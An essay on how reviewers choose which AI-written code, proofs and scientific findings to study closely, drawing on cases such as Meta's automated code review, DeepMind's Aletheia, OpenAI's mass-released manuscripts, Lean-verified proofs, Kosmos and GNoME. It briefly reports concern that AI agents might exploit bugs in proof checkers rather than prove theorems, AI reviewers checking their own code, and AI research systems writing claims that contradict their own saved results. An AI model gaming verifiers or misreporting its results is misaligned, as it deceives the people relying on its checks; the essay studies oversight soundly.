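# Choosing which machine-produced results people study in depth

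## Why most machine-produced results go unread, and the ways of choosing which to read

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, scientific analyses and computer code far faster than qualified people can read them, so someone has to decide which outputs to study carefully and which to leave unread. Tax authorities and drug regulators have long had the same problem, because they cannot examine every return or investigate every report of a side effect. AI has quickly made the unread share much larger. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one day, and some of the people who build the leading AI models say they have largely stopped reading the code that goes into those models.

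The best figures on machine output come from software, because companies log every change to their code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024 (Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*). Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. They are still about the right unit for measuring a reader's workload.

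Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that people read no faster than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, dates the shift to the last one or one and a half generations of models. Those are two people's remarks, but Bodkin and colleagues also counted the comments that human reviewers left on proposed changes in open-source AI projects. By mid-2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes that showed traces of AI use, and to 46% for those that showed none. The amount of code from regular contributors nearly tripled over the same period, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. Comments are also only a rough measure of attention,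 since a person can read closely and write nothing.

People still use or reject work they haven't read, based on whatever they can check easily. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, when claims arrive faster than a community can verify them, the community properly checks only some and judges the rest by proxies such as benchmark scores or formal compliance. Authors then gain more from improving how their work does on these proxies than from being right. The model is stylised and uses no field data. It also assumes that claims are checked at random, so it leaves out how readers decide which claims to check.

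### Terms and a running example

A machine-produced result is a proof, finding, analysis or piece of code that comes mainly from an AI system. Deep study means that a qualified person reads the result carefully enough to judge whether it is right and to explain why it holds. Skimming the summary or running the code once without an error does not count. A selection rule is a procedure for deciding which results to study deeply. Choosing whatever the head of the group finds interesting is also a selection rule, and probably a common one.

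Suppose a research group's AI agents produce 10,000 results, and its staff have time to read 200 of them in depth. Unknown to the group, 500 of the results are wrong. This is an error rate of 5%, where the error rate is the share of all results, read and unread, that are wrong. One faulty data-cleaning script, reused in many of the analyses, caused 300 of the errors. These 300 form an error class, a group of errors with the same cause. The other 200 are unrelated mistakes, such as a mistyped constant or a misread table.

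Readers also miss errors. The detection rate is the chance that a reader or an automatic reviewer notices an error in a result that contains one. If the group's readers have a detection rate of 80% and ten of the results they read are wrong, they will report about eight. A group that doesn't account for the missed errors will underestimate how many of its results are wrong.

### Four selection rules

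Random sampling picks the 200 results by chance alone. The group lists all its results (the sampling frame), fixes in advance each one's chance of being picked (the selection probability, here 2%) and lets a random-number generator choose. Supporters of this rule like it because nobody's hunches or blind spots can bias the sample. Findings from the 200 therefore hold for all 10,000, within a margin that statisticians can calculate. The rule is also hard to game, since a careless contributor cannot know which work will be picked. Its drawback is that readers spend most of their time on sound work. In the example, about 190 of the 200 results they read have nothing wrong, and about 490 errors stay unread.

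Risk-based selection picks out the results judged most likely to be wrong, or most harmful if wrong. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses at large scale. Over a year, the amount of code in each human-submitted change there rose by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer by 51%, which together imply roughly three times as much code per developer. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta's response includes a machine-learned score that estimates how likely each change is to cause trouble, chiefly a failure in the live service. In one example setting, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause such failures.

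If the research group had a score that good for its own errors, the 1,000 riskiest results would contain 300 of the 500 wrong ones. A random sample of 200 from that thousand would include about 60 errors, compared with ten in a sample of 200 from all the results. That yield is the main reason people give for the rule. The other reason is the consequences of a missed error. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, argues that how fast a team can stop reading every line depends on how hard it is to check work nobody read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. An error in an internal chart can wait for someone to notice it, but a group may sensibly read a dosing calculation even when it looks sound, because an error there can't wait.

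A surprise flag marks a result that departs from what a stated model or prior belief predicts. The group might flag an effect five times larger than earlier work found, or a proof of a statement that most specialists thought false. Drug-safety agencies similarly screen reports of side effects for a drug and a symptom that appear together more often than expected. An unexpected result is usually either a mistake or a discovery, and both are worth reading carefully. The idea hardly appears in this form in software. The closest criterion in Bodkin and colleagues is novelty, which they list among the reasons an auditor might pick a piece of work. The rule misses errors that produce the expected answer. If the faulty script pulls every estimate towards the value people already believed, the rule will flag none of its 300 wrong results.

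The fourth rule is to have a machine read the results first. A filter is an automatic reviewer, now usually a language model, that passes some results on to human readers and holds back the rest. A risk score can work from facts about a change, such as its size or who wrote it, whereas a language-model filter reads the content. Meta's system uses both. Its language model sorts what each change does into safe and risky categories. The system accepts a change without a human reader only if everything the change does falls into a safe category and the model's stated confidence is at least eight out of ten. The argument for filters is that they can handle large numbers of results. When Adams and colleagues wrote, Meta's system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use.

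It is harder to tell how well the filtering works. Adams and colleagues report that changes that went through the system were later reversed a third as often as other changes, and were followed by live failures a fiftieth as often. But the system picks changes that look safe, so some of that gap, perhaps most of it, would exist even if the language model added nothing. Anthropic, which uses an automated reviewer to read proposed changes, looked back at past incidents on its chatbot site and reports that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. This was a hard test, because those bugs had already reached the public.

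*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But if this practice is anywhere near that common, many filters may have the same blind spots as the systems they check.

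### Three questions that reading can answer

The group might use its 200 readings to estimate how many of the 10,000 results are wrong, to find the wrong ones so that it can fix or withdraw them, or to learn something from the results, such as why a proof works or what keeps going wrong in the analyses. People often call all three aims "review", then pick a selection rule that serves one of them and draw conclusions about another.

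Random sampling is a good way to estimate how many results are wrong, because the 200 results the readers study differ only by chance from the 9,800 they don't. But it finds few of the errors themselves. With a detection rate of 80%, the group would find about eight of the 500. Risk-based selection is more useful for fixing errors, since it puts about 60 wrong results in front of the readers, but it gives a misleading error rate. Those 60 are 30% of the 200 results read, and a manager who applied that rate to all 10,000 would report 3,000 wrong results instead of 500. The group cannot correct the estimate from the readings alone, because nobody has read any of the 9,000 results with lower risk scores, which contain 200 of the 500 errors.

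Trends can mislead in the same way. If the group improves its risk score between one batch and the next, its readers will find more errors in the second batch even if the work is just as good, and quality will appear to fall. Bodkin and colleagues, whose comprehension audits would have AI researchers explain their work to an outside examiner, want some audits chosen at random so that trends are meaningful. They also want reports to separate audits chosen for coverage from those that auditors chose because something looked risky. Random selection will find fewer errors, since each random reading could have gone to a result more likely to contain one, and with only 200 readings the loss would be noticeable.

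Reading to learn new ideas calls for yet another way of choosing. If 50 of the 10,000 results contain an idea that would change how the group works, a random draw of 200 will include one of them on average. Risk-based selection may do no better, because important results can be entirely correct, and a filter that forwards only doubtful work gives readers the worst results instead of the best. Surprise flags look more promising, at least where the new idea leads to an unexpected answer.

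Before AI, people who reviewed one another's code seem to have spent most of their effort on this third aim. Osmani cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which developers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but only 14% of the 570 review comments that the researchers classified concerned defects. The rest were for things like teaching, sharing context and suggesting better approaches. Selecting results only to catch errors would lose much of that, and counting errors would not reveal the loss.

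### Shared causes and isolated slips

How much reading 200 results helps with the other 9,800 depends heavily on what caused the errors. A reader who finds a mistyped constant fixes one result and learns almost nothing about the rest. But the faulty script caused 300 errors, and a random sample of 200 results should include about six of them. If a reader traces even one of those to the script, the group can search its list for every analysis that used the script, and so deal with 60% of all its errors after reading 2% of its results. Errors like these, which share a cause that keeps producing them, are called systematic errors.

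That outcome depends on the reader asking why the result is wrong. A reader who only marks it "incorrect" has found one wrong result out of 500. It also depends on the class being large. If the script had spoiled 20 results instead of 300, the random draw would more likely than not have contained none of them.

A single flaw can affect many AI-produced results, since the same model, working from the same instructions, may produce thousands of them. One of Meta's AI tools works from "runbooks", stored prompts that each describe one type of code change. A runbook with a good safety record may put up to 2,000 changes a day into use without human review, so a flaw in its prompt could repeat the same kind of error across many changes within hours. For this reason, Adams and colleagues explain, Meta judges the runbook as well as each change. It checks the past 60 days for failures in live use,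 reversals and rejections by human reviewers, and if the record is bad, none of the runbook's changes can skip human review. When a conventional program makes changes by fixed rules, engineers can vet the program once and skip the check on each change. They still check each change from a language model, because the model's output varies with the surrounding code and from one run to the next.

The dangerous case is a class of error that the selection rule cannot detect. Suppose the group's risk score is based on past failures, none of which involved a data-cleaning script, and its filter, which comes from the same family of models that wrote the script, did not flag it. The script's errors also look ordinary, so they raise no surprise flag. The group could then read 200 results from every batch for a year without opening an affected analysis. A random draw would include about six per batch,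 but that helps only if readers trace the results back to the script.

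## How mathematicians have chosen among AI-written proofs

Two large batches of AI-written mathematics show how people choose what to read when they cannot read everything. A Google DeepMind team filtered the first batch before its own readers saw it and counted what passed. The second was hundreds of papers that OpenAI published at once, letting anyone interested choose which to read.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

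Since 2023, Thomas Bloom has run a website cataloguing over a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025 the DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems the site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that they could not have graded answers to all 700, so they used Aletheia's built-in verifier as a filter. The verifier reads proposed solutions in ordinary mathematical language, and it marked 212 answers as potentially correct.

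A group of mathematicians then went through the 212. Most were not specialists in the problems, and the team put speed first, accepting that some judgments might be noisy. This left 27 candidates. A smaller group of specialists studied these carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

The team marked 200 answers as right or wrong and left the other 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Of the 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. Someone who opened an answer that the verifier had passed therefore had about a one in fifteen chance of finding a useful one. Only 27 answers reached the specialists, so at least 110 of the 137 "flawed" grades seem to come from the quick pass.

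Feng and colleagues report that the longest and most arduous step was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, rather than checking the proofs. Before that step, well over 13 answers counted as useful, and nine looked new at one point. In the end 13 remained, of which five looked new, three repeated solutions that people had already found, and five pointed to existing papers. The answer to one problem was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they were solving an Erdős problem.

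The 50 answers that were correct but beside the point are a good example of an error class. Some came from mistakes in the wording of the problem. Most came about because nobody had told Aletheia about the conventions on Bloom's site, so it often took a technical term in a valid sense that Erdős had not intended. Once readers had worked this out, the team knew what to add to the instructions for a later run. A computer check of the logic would have found nothing wrong, because the proofs were valid. In one case Bloom's site had accurately copied a question from a 1995 paper by Erdős, and only outside experts noticed that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

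Nobody seems to have sampled the 488 answers the verifier rejected. Feng and colleagues report grades only for the 212 it passed, so their figures show how often it passed a bad answer but not how often it rejected a good one. If even 2% of the 488 were correct in the intended sense, the team missed about ten such answers, nearly as many as it found. Grading a random 50 of the rejected answers would have put a rough upper limit on the number missed, with about a quarter as many readings as the 212 took. The team wanted to find some solved problems, so it was reasonable to use its scarce readers elsewhere, but anyone deciding whether to trust a similar verifier would want to know how often it rejects correct answers.

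The study is still more open about failures than most. Feng and colleagues say that people arguing that AI speeds up mathematics usually present only the successes. They gave the failures equal prominence on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so OpenAI published something on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Many of the papers, one of which is 199 pages long, would take a careful reader far longer than three hours.

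Many of the manuscripts came with files in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Published counts vary. *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, gives about a third of the results, and Leech and colleagues give 42% with a complete Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives around 45% of the papers with at least some Lean code, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his Xena Project blog. The counts probably differ because some people count papers and others count problems, and because some include partial files. OpenAI had also said it would add more files as it obtained them.

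OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. One sign error led to all three withdrawals (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof.

Within days of the release, OpenAI had also revised 14 other manuscripts. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that the changes repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed one outdated citation. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI would correct errors promptly and withdraw any paper it could not fix. Five weeks later, on November 12, Xena still counted three withdrawals.

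### What people opened first

OpenAI did not assign readers to papers, so people chose for themselves, and many started with their own field. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow compiled a reading list, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that covers 188 papers, about a quarter of the release: 73 in theoretical computer science, 50 in combinatorics and 65 in areas such as logic, quantum computing and probability. The list includes each paper's claimed result, puts a badge on the groups of papers that have a Lean proof, and repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

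Sorting papers by field makes good use of readers, because specialists need less time per paper than outsiders and are more likely to notice mistakes. But the number of readers a paper gets then depends on how many people in its field have time to spare, which has little to do with whether the paper is right.

Leech and colleagues instead began with the most famous problems, and considered how significant and original each result was, whether it had a Lean proof, and whether others could build on it. They started with a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread. The theorem rules out zeros of the function in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who published a digest of some of the results two days after the release, called this one "a very strong intermediate result".

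A famous result can be a poor place to look for errors if the doubtful steps are in other papers. The release includes a 62-page answer to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether any procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. A reader could find nothing wrong in all 62 pages and still not know whether the theorem holds. The theorem about zeros is a better choice in this respect because four other papers in the release cite it. Reading the papers that others depend on would catch errors like the sign error earlier, though none of these digests chooses papers mainly this way. Errors that spread from paper to paper also cluster, which makes their number harder to estimate from a sample.

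Readers who want to learn new mathematics should probably favour papers with a Lean proof, because they are less likely to spend a month on a false theorem, while readers looking for mistakes should start with papers without one. A reading list that marks which papers have Lean proofs helps both groups, as long as readers know their goal.

金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians, whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association, issued a statement on October 7 saying that mathematicians had not asked for this work and urging them to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Tao shared the statement. If specialists in a field joined the boycott, papers in that field would appear free of errors only because too few people had read them.

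### Why three in 722 is not an error rate

Three of the 722 papers, or 0.4%, were withdrawn. An error rate can't be calculated from this without knowing how many of the papers people had studied closely enough to find such a mistake, and nobody appears to have counted.

The estimated share of bad papers depends heavily on how many papers specialists read in depth, and that number is missing. About 400 of the papers came without Lean code. Suppose specialists had read 60 of these in depth and caught 80% of the bad ones. Finding three bad papers would then suggest nearly four among the 60, or about 6%. If specialists had read all 400 equally well, the same three would suggest less than 1%. The 6% would apply only to the 60 papers people had chosen to read, mostly famous results or results in popular fields.

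It is also unclear what to count. Three papers were withdrawn, but all because of a single error. OpenAI withdrew only papers it could not repair. Adding the 14 revisions gives 17 in 722, or 2.4%, but some of those revisions fixed faulty proofs while others only clarified the wording. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research at the frontier of mathematics. Human authors also publish many small mistakes. Quanta Magazine reports that a startup, Axiom Math, found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while translating the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, into Lean.

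The number of withdrawals did not change between October 7 and November 12. That is mildly encouraging. The release may contain few serious errors, but it is also possible that most people stopped reading after the first few famous papers.

The Aletheia team graded, or tried to grade, every answer that passed its filter, so an error rate can be calculated from the study, but only for filtered answers from one agent on one list of problems. For the OpenAI release, there are only accounts of particular errors that someone happened to find. Such accounts can establish that a kind of error occurs and how it spreads, and the sign error is good evidence that a single mistake can invalidate several papers. They can't show how common such mistakes are, since people seldom publish a list of the papers they read and found sound. They also can't show which way of choosing papers finds the most errors,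 because that would require trying two selection rules on the same batch.

### Reading the statement instead of the proof

If Lean has checked every step of a proof, a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the proof, but somebody still has to check that the theorem in the Lean file matches the one in the paper. Buzzard's post lists four questions to ask about Lean code written by AI, and the first is whether the two theorems match.

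His example is a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and the computer accepts it as well-formed. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would come out. A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because an AI system can prove it.

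In the OpenAI release, the usual problem was simply that the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts around 38 such cases among the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never said that the files covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some of the files were unfinished. Still, a reader who took the presence of Lean code as proof of the main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

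Reading the statement alone can also take a lot of work. Axiom's Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the classification's exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

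Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean accepts all of it without errors. Checking this can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the last two questions as whether the code proves the theorem as stated and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof. Software can answer both. As of November 12, people had not yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's release, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

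A paper can also come with a sound Lean proof and still contain a bad argument. Torres describes work in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof of a result OpenAI had announced earlier, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean check establishes the theorem, but anyone who wants to learn from the written argument why it is true still has to check that argument separately.

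### How people read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. Versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

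Nobody could read the proof, so people read the statement and had computers check the rest. The statement was unusually easy to trust because Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a version of it that experts had vetted. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's version of the statement, and several separate programs had accepted the proof. The communities declared full confidence in the proof.

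They used several checkers because any one of them might have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. He responded by building a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the communities ran it on Alpöge's code.

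Dozens of volunteers tested this proof within a day, while many of OpenAI's Lean files had gone five weeks without the same tests. The fame of the Riemann hypothesis surely explains much of that speed. Giving this proof priority may well be right, since so much other mathematics assumes the hypothesis. But because it got priority, the care people took over it doesn't show how well anyone has checked a typical proof.

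Understanding the proof has taken longer, and mathematicians have long disputed whether they should be satisfied with a theorem before they understand it. According to Torres, Tao ranks such results by how "digested" they are, and places this one at the opposite end from proofs that people can read. By November 22 the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. As he explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses that it states in classical terms but does not prove outright. A reader can at least pick one of the 13 and work on it. Three days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original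 length. They also posted a 300,000-line edition meant to be more readable.

A human-written attempt at the same problem was received very differently. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added a note saying that several people had told him of problems they had found in the argument with the help of AI models. Conrad may already have known about some of those problems, so this isn't a fair comparison of human and machine readers.

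## Expert spot-checks of AI findings in other sciences

A computer can confirm a Lean proof that nobody understands, but no program can confirm a finding about mice or crystals. Checking whether a gene becomes less active with age requires the measurements, the code that analysed them and enough knowledge of the field to tell whether the analysis suits the question. Even a faultless calculation may start from mislabelled samples, and sometimes only a new experiment can show whether the finding is true. These checks are slow, so experts have examined only small parts of what AI systems have produced.

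### Kosmos and its 102 graded statements

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question and works on them for up to 12 hours. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. It produces three or four written accounts of discoveries with about 25 claims each, or roughly 75 to 100 claims in total. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists grade 102 statements from three reports.

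For statements from data analysis, the graders received the dataset and tried to reproduce the finding with their own code, without seeing what Kosmos had written. For statements from the literature, they looked for supporting papers. For interpretations, they judged only whether the statement followed reasonably from the surrounding results, which they were to assume were correct.

The graders found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The figure was 85.5% for data analysis, 82.1% for literature and 57.9% for interpretation, which matches 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19. The interpretation figure is probably too high, because graders took the underlying results for granted and some of those must have been wrong. If 85.5% of the results were right, and errors in the results were unrelated to errors in the reasoning, only about half of the interpretations would be both well reasoned and based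 on correct results. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

Graders could also answer "unsure". The organisers reviewed those answers. If a statement was unclear or incomplete, they clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. Ordinary readers of a Kosmos report don't get these clarifications.

In one of the refuted statements, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two kinds of molecule in mouse brains. The grader found that the system had mixed up the values for some of the mice, and that the real correlation was weak and not significant. Such a mix-up could invalidate every other claim that relies on the same values.

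People seem to have caught one repeated error. In the instructions for a run on solar cells, they warned Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of a cell's quality, and told it to use the values in a supplied table if the numbers disagreed. As with Aletheia, recognising a repeated error let people guard against it in later runs.

According to the graders' instructions, the statements are a random sample. If so, the grades are evidence about the other statements in those three reports. They are weaker evidence about Kosmos in general than grades for a hundred statements from a hundred reports would be, because errors within one report often share a cause. Mitchener and colleagues also call the three reports "representative", which suggests that somebody picked them. I expect interpretation to be the weakest type of statement elsewhere too, since the suspected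 cause is a tendency of the system rather than a quirk of one dataset, but the percentages could easily differ.

Checking all of a run's claims would take far longer than producing them. The team assumes that an expert needs two hours for each data analysis, and about half of the graded statements came from data analyses. At that rate, redoing the analyses behind one run's claims would take roughly 80 to 110 hours. The team had its own data-analysis agent test two of the featured discoveries five times each, and every attempt supported the claim. But Kosmos uses the same agent, so the repeated tests could have shared its mistakes. The team also tested both discoveries on data from other groups, which is stronger evidence.

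An outside check of Kosmos was less favourable. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, gave it three problems in radiation biology, rebuilt its analyses and tested how often randomly chosen genes did as well as the ones it proposed. One hypothesis linked the activity of certain DNA-repair genes to a cell's response to radiation. It was based on four cell lines, and about 76% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Kosmos also proposed a 12-gene score to predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. The score beat about 98% of random scores on one measure but was unremarkable on another.

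The second hypothesis named two genes. One did no better than chance, but only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched the other, CDO1. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, but the strength of this evidence depends on how Kosmos found the gene. If it searched thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it would have had dozens of similar candidates to choose from. A reader could learn whether it did so only from the record of the search. The auditors also tested the claims on the datasets that Kosmos had used, so CDO1 still needs a test on new data.

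Three hypotheses from one field are far too few to estimate an error rate. Edison is still developing Kosmos, and *Announcing Edison Advances* (White, Skarlinski and Hinks, 2026) lists understanding AI scientists' mistakes among the company's aims.

### Comparing claims with the record

Readers can sometimes find an error without redoing any analysis, by comparing a system's claims with the code it ran and the results it saved. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* for four AI research systems, including their own, XCIENTIST. The systems had worked on three computing problems: memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting and neural networks that solve heat equations.

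A language model extracted the main claims and checked whether each agreed with the cited literature, the code and the experiments. It labelled each result "supported", "drifted" (a confirmed mismatch) or "unverifiable". Some claims needed more than one kind of support, so the audit's 706 checks cover fewer than 706 claims.

In one mismatch, a system wrote that a training technique had helped slightly on one heat problem and made results worse on two others. The saved results showed the reverse, because the system had mixed up the runs that used the technique with those that didn't. The claim sounds plausible, and nobody could have caught the mistake from the write-up alone.

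The first pass found 17 mismatches and left 198 checks unverifiable. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model with web access, recheck those 198. It found support for 135 and mismatches in 35, and could not decide the other 28. The mismatch rate was therefore about 18% among the checks that the first pass could not settle, compared with 3% among those it had settled. Part of the gap may come from the second model's wider search, which might also have found mismatches among the claims that the first pass accepted. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that claims nobody could check are as reliable as the ones that were easy to check.

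People reviewed only 20 of the 706 checks. They kept the model's label in 14 and changed it to "supported" in the other six. In five of those six, the reviewers had recovered missing records of a run or its results, and in the sixth they read the claim's wording differently from the model.

The 20 records, which Wang and colleagues call "selected", were clearly not typical of the whole. Half were labelled "unverifiable", compared with 28% of all checks after the first pass. The 70% agreement therefore can't be applied to the other 686, and the team did not use it to adjust its results. At most seven of the 20 had been labelled "supported", which is too few to show how often the model wrongly accepts claims, such as those based on invented results.

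A claim that the audit labels "supported" agrees with the record, but the experiment behind it may still have been badly designed. XCIENTIST had the best scores, and its makers ran the audit, although they say that most of its advantage came from fewer unverifiable claims. In the first pass, 7% of XCIENTIST's checks were unverifiable, compared with 42% to 59% for the other systems. This result seems useful for anyone with few people to check results, because good records let them check more claims in the same time.

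### Crystals that exist only in a database

Materials science had this problem earlier, and with much larger numbers. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, reported that GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, had found 2.2 million crystals that should be stable according to calculations. *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery* (2025) reports more than 380,000 proposed structures, of which independent laboratories have validated under 5%. The 5% figure is rough and mostly reflects how few structures anyone has tried to make, so it does not mean that the rest are wrong.

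Experts could not realistically have read the whole list of 380,000 crystal structures. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), experts took an average of 23 minutes to assess one predicted recipe for making a material. If judging a crystal structure took as long, one person would need more than 70 years of full-time work to judge them all.

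In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The Stack quotes them as saying that many entries throughout the database rely on an ordering of metal ions that is unlikely in the real world. According to Silicon Republic, DeepMind said it stood by all the claims in its paper.

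The complaint about ordering is that the calculations behind such databases assume each element occupies its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, similar metals often swap places, and chemists may already know the disordered material that results. Since the assumption is built into the method, an expert who recognises its effects in a few entries has good reason to suspect the same error in thousands of others.

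### Forty-one new compounds, or none

In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Helix (2026), a Northwestern University publication, describes how the robot mixed and heated the ingredients and the system automatically identified the products from X-ray patterns.

The 41 compounds were few enough to check all of them. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. In their view, about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and other chemists had already reported most of the rest.

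The developers eventually checked the patterns by hand too. In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been included in the system's training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

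Two groups of experts looked at the same measurements, and one found no new compounds while the other confirmed 36 successes. They disagree less about the X-ray patterns than these counts suggest. The developers count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material. Aletheia's graders had to make a similar distinction between correct answers and useful ones. A group that wants an error rate has to define an error before the reading starts, or its critics can reasonably calculate a very different rate from the same sample. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, treats A-Lab as evidence of automated synthesis and uses the corrected figures and the narrower meaning of "new".

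### Testing predictions in a furnace

The best recent test of such predictions is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). It describes attempts to make 34 compounds that three large public databases list as stable or nearly so. GNoME's own list was not among the three. The researchers melted each mixture several times, heated some samples at 1000 °C for a week and compared the X-ray patterns with the predictions.

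Eight of the 34 formed either the predicted structure or another ordered one with the same composition. The team learned only from a later, more thorough literature search that three of the eight were already known. Three others were entirely new compounds.

The disorder that Cheetham and Seshadri described in GNoME also appeared here. A published model estimates from a compound's formula how likely its elements are to share positions. It gave a probability above 50% for 14 of the targets. None of the 14 demonstrably formed the predicted structure, and nine produced a disordered version of it. However, the X-ray data for three of those nine fit the ordered and disordered structures equally well. Two of the three contain iron and cobalt, which are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost identically.

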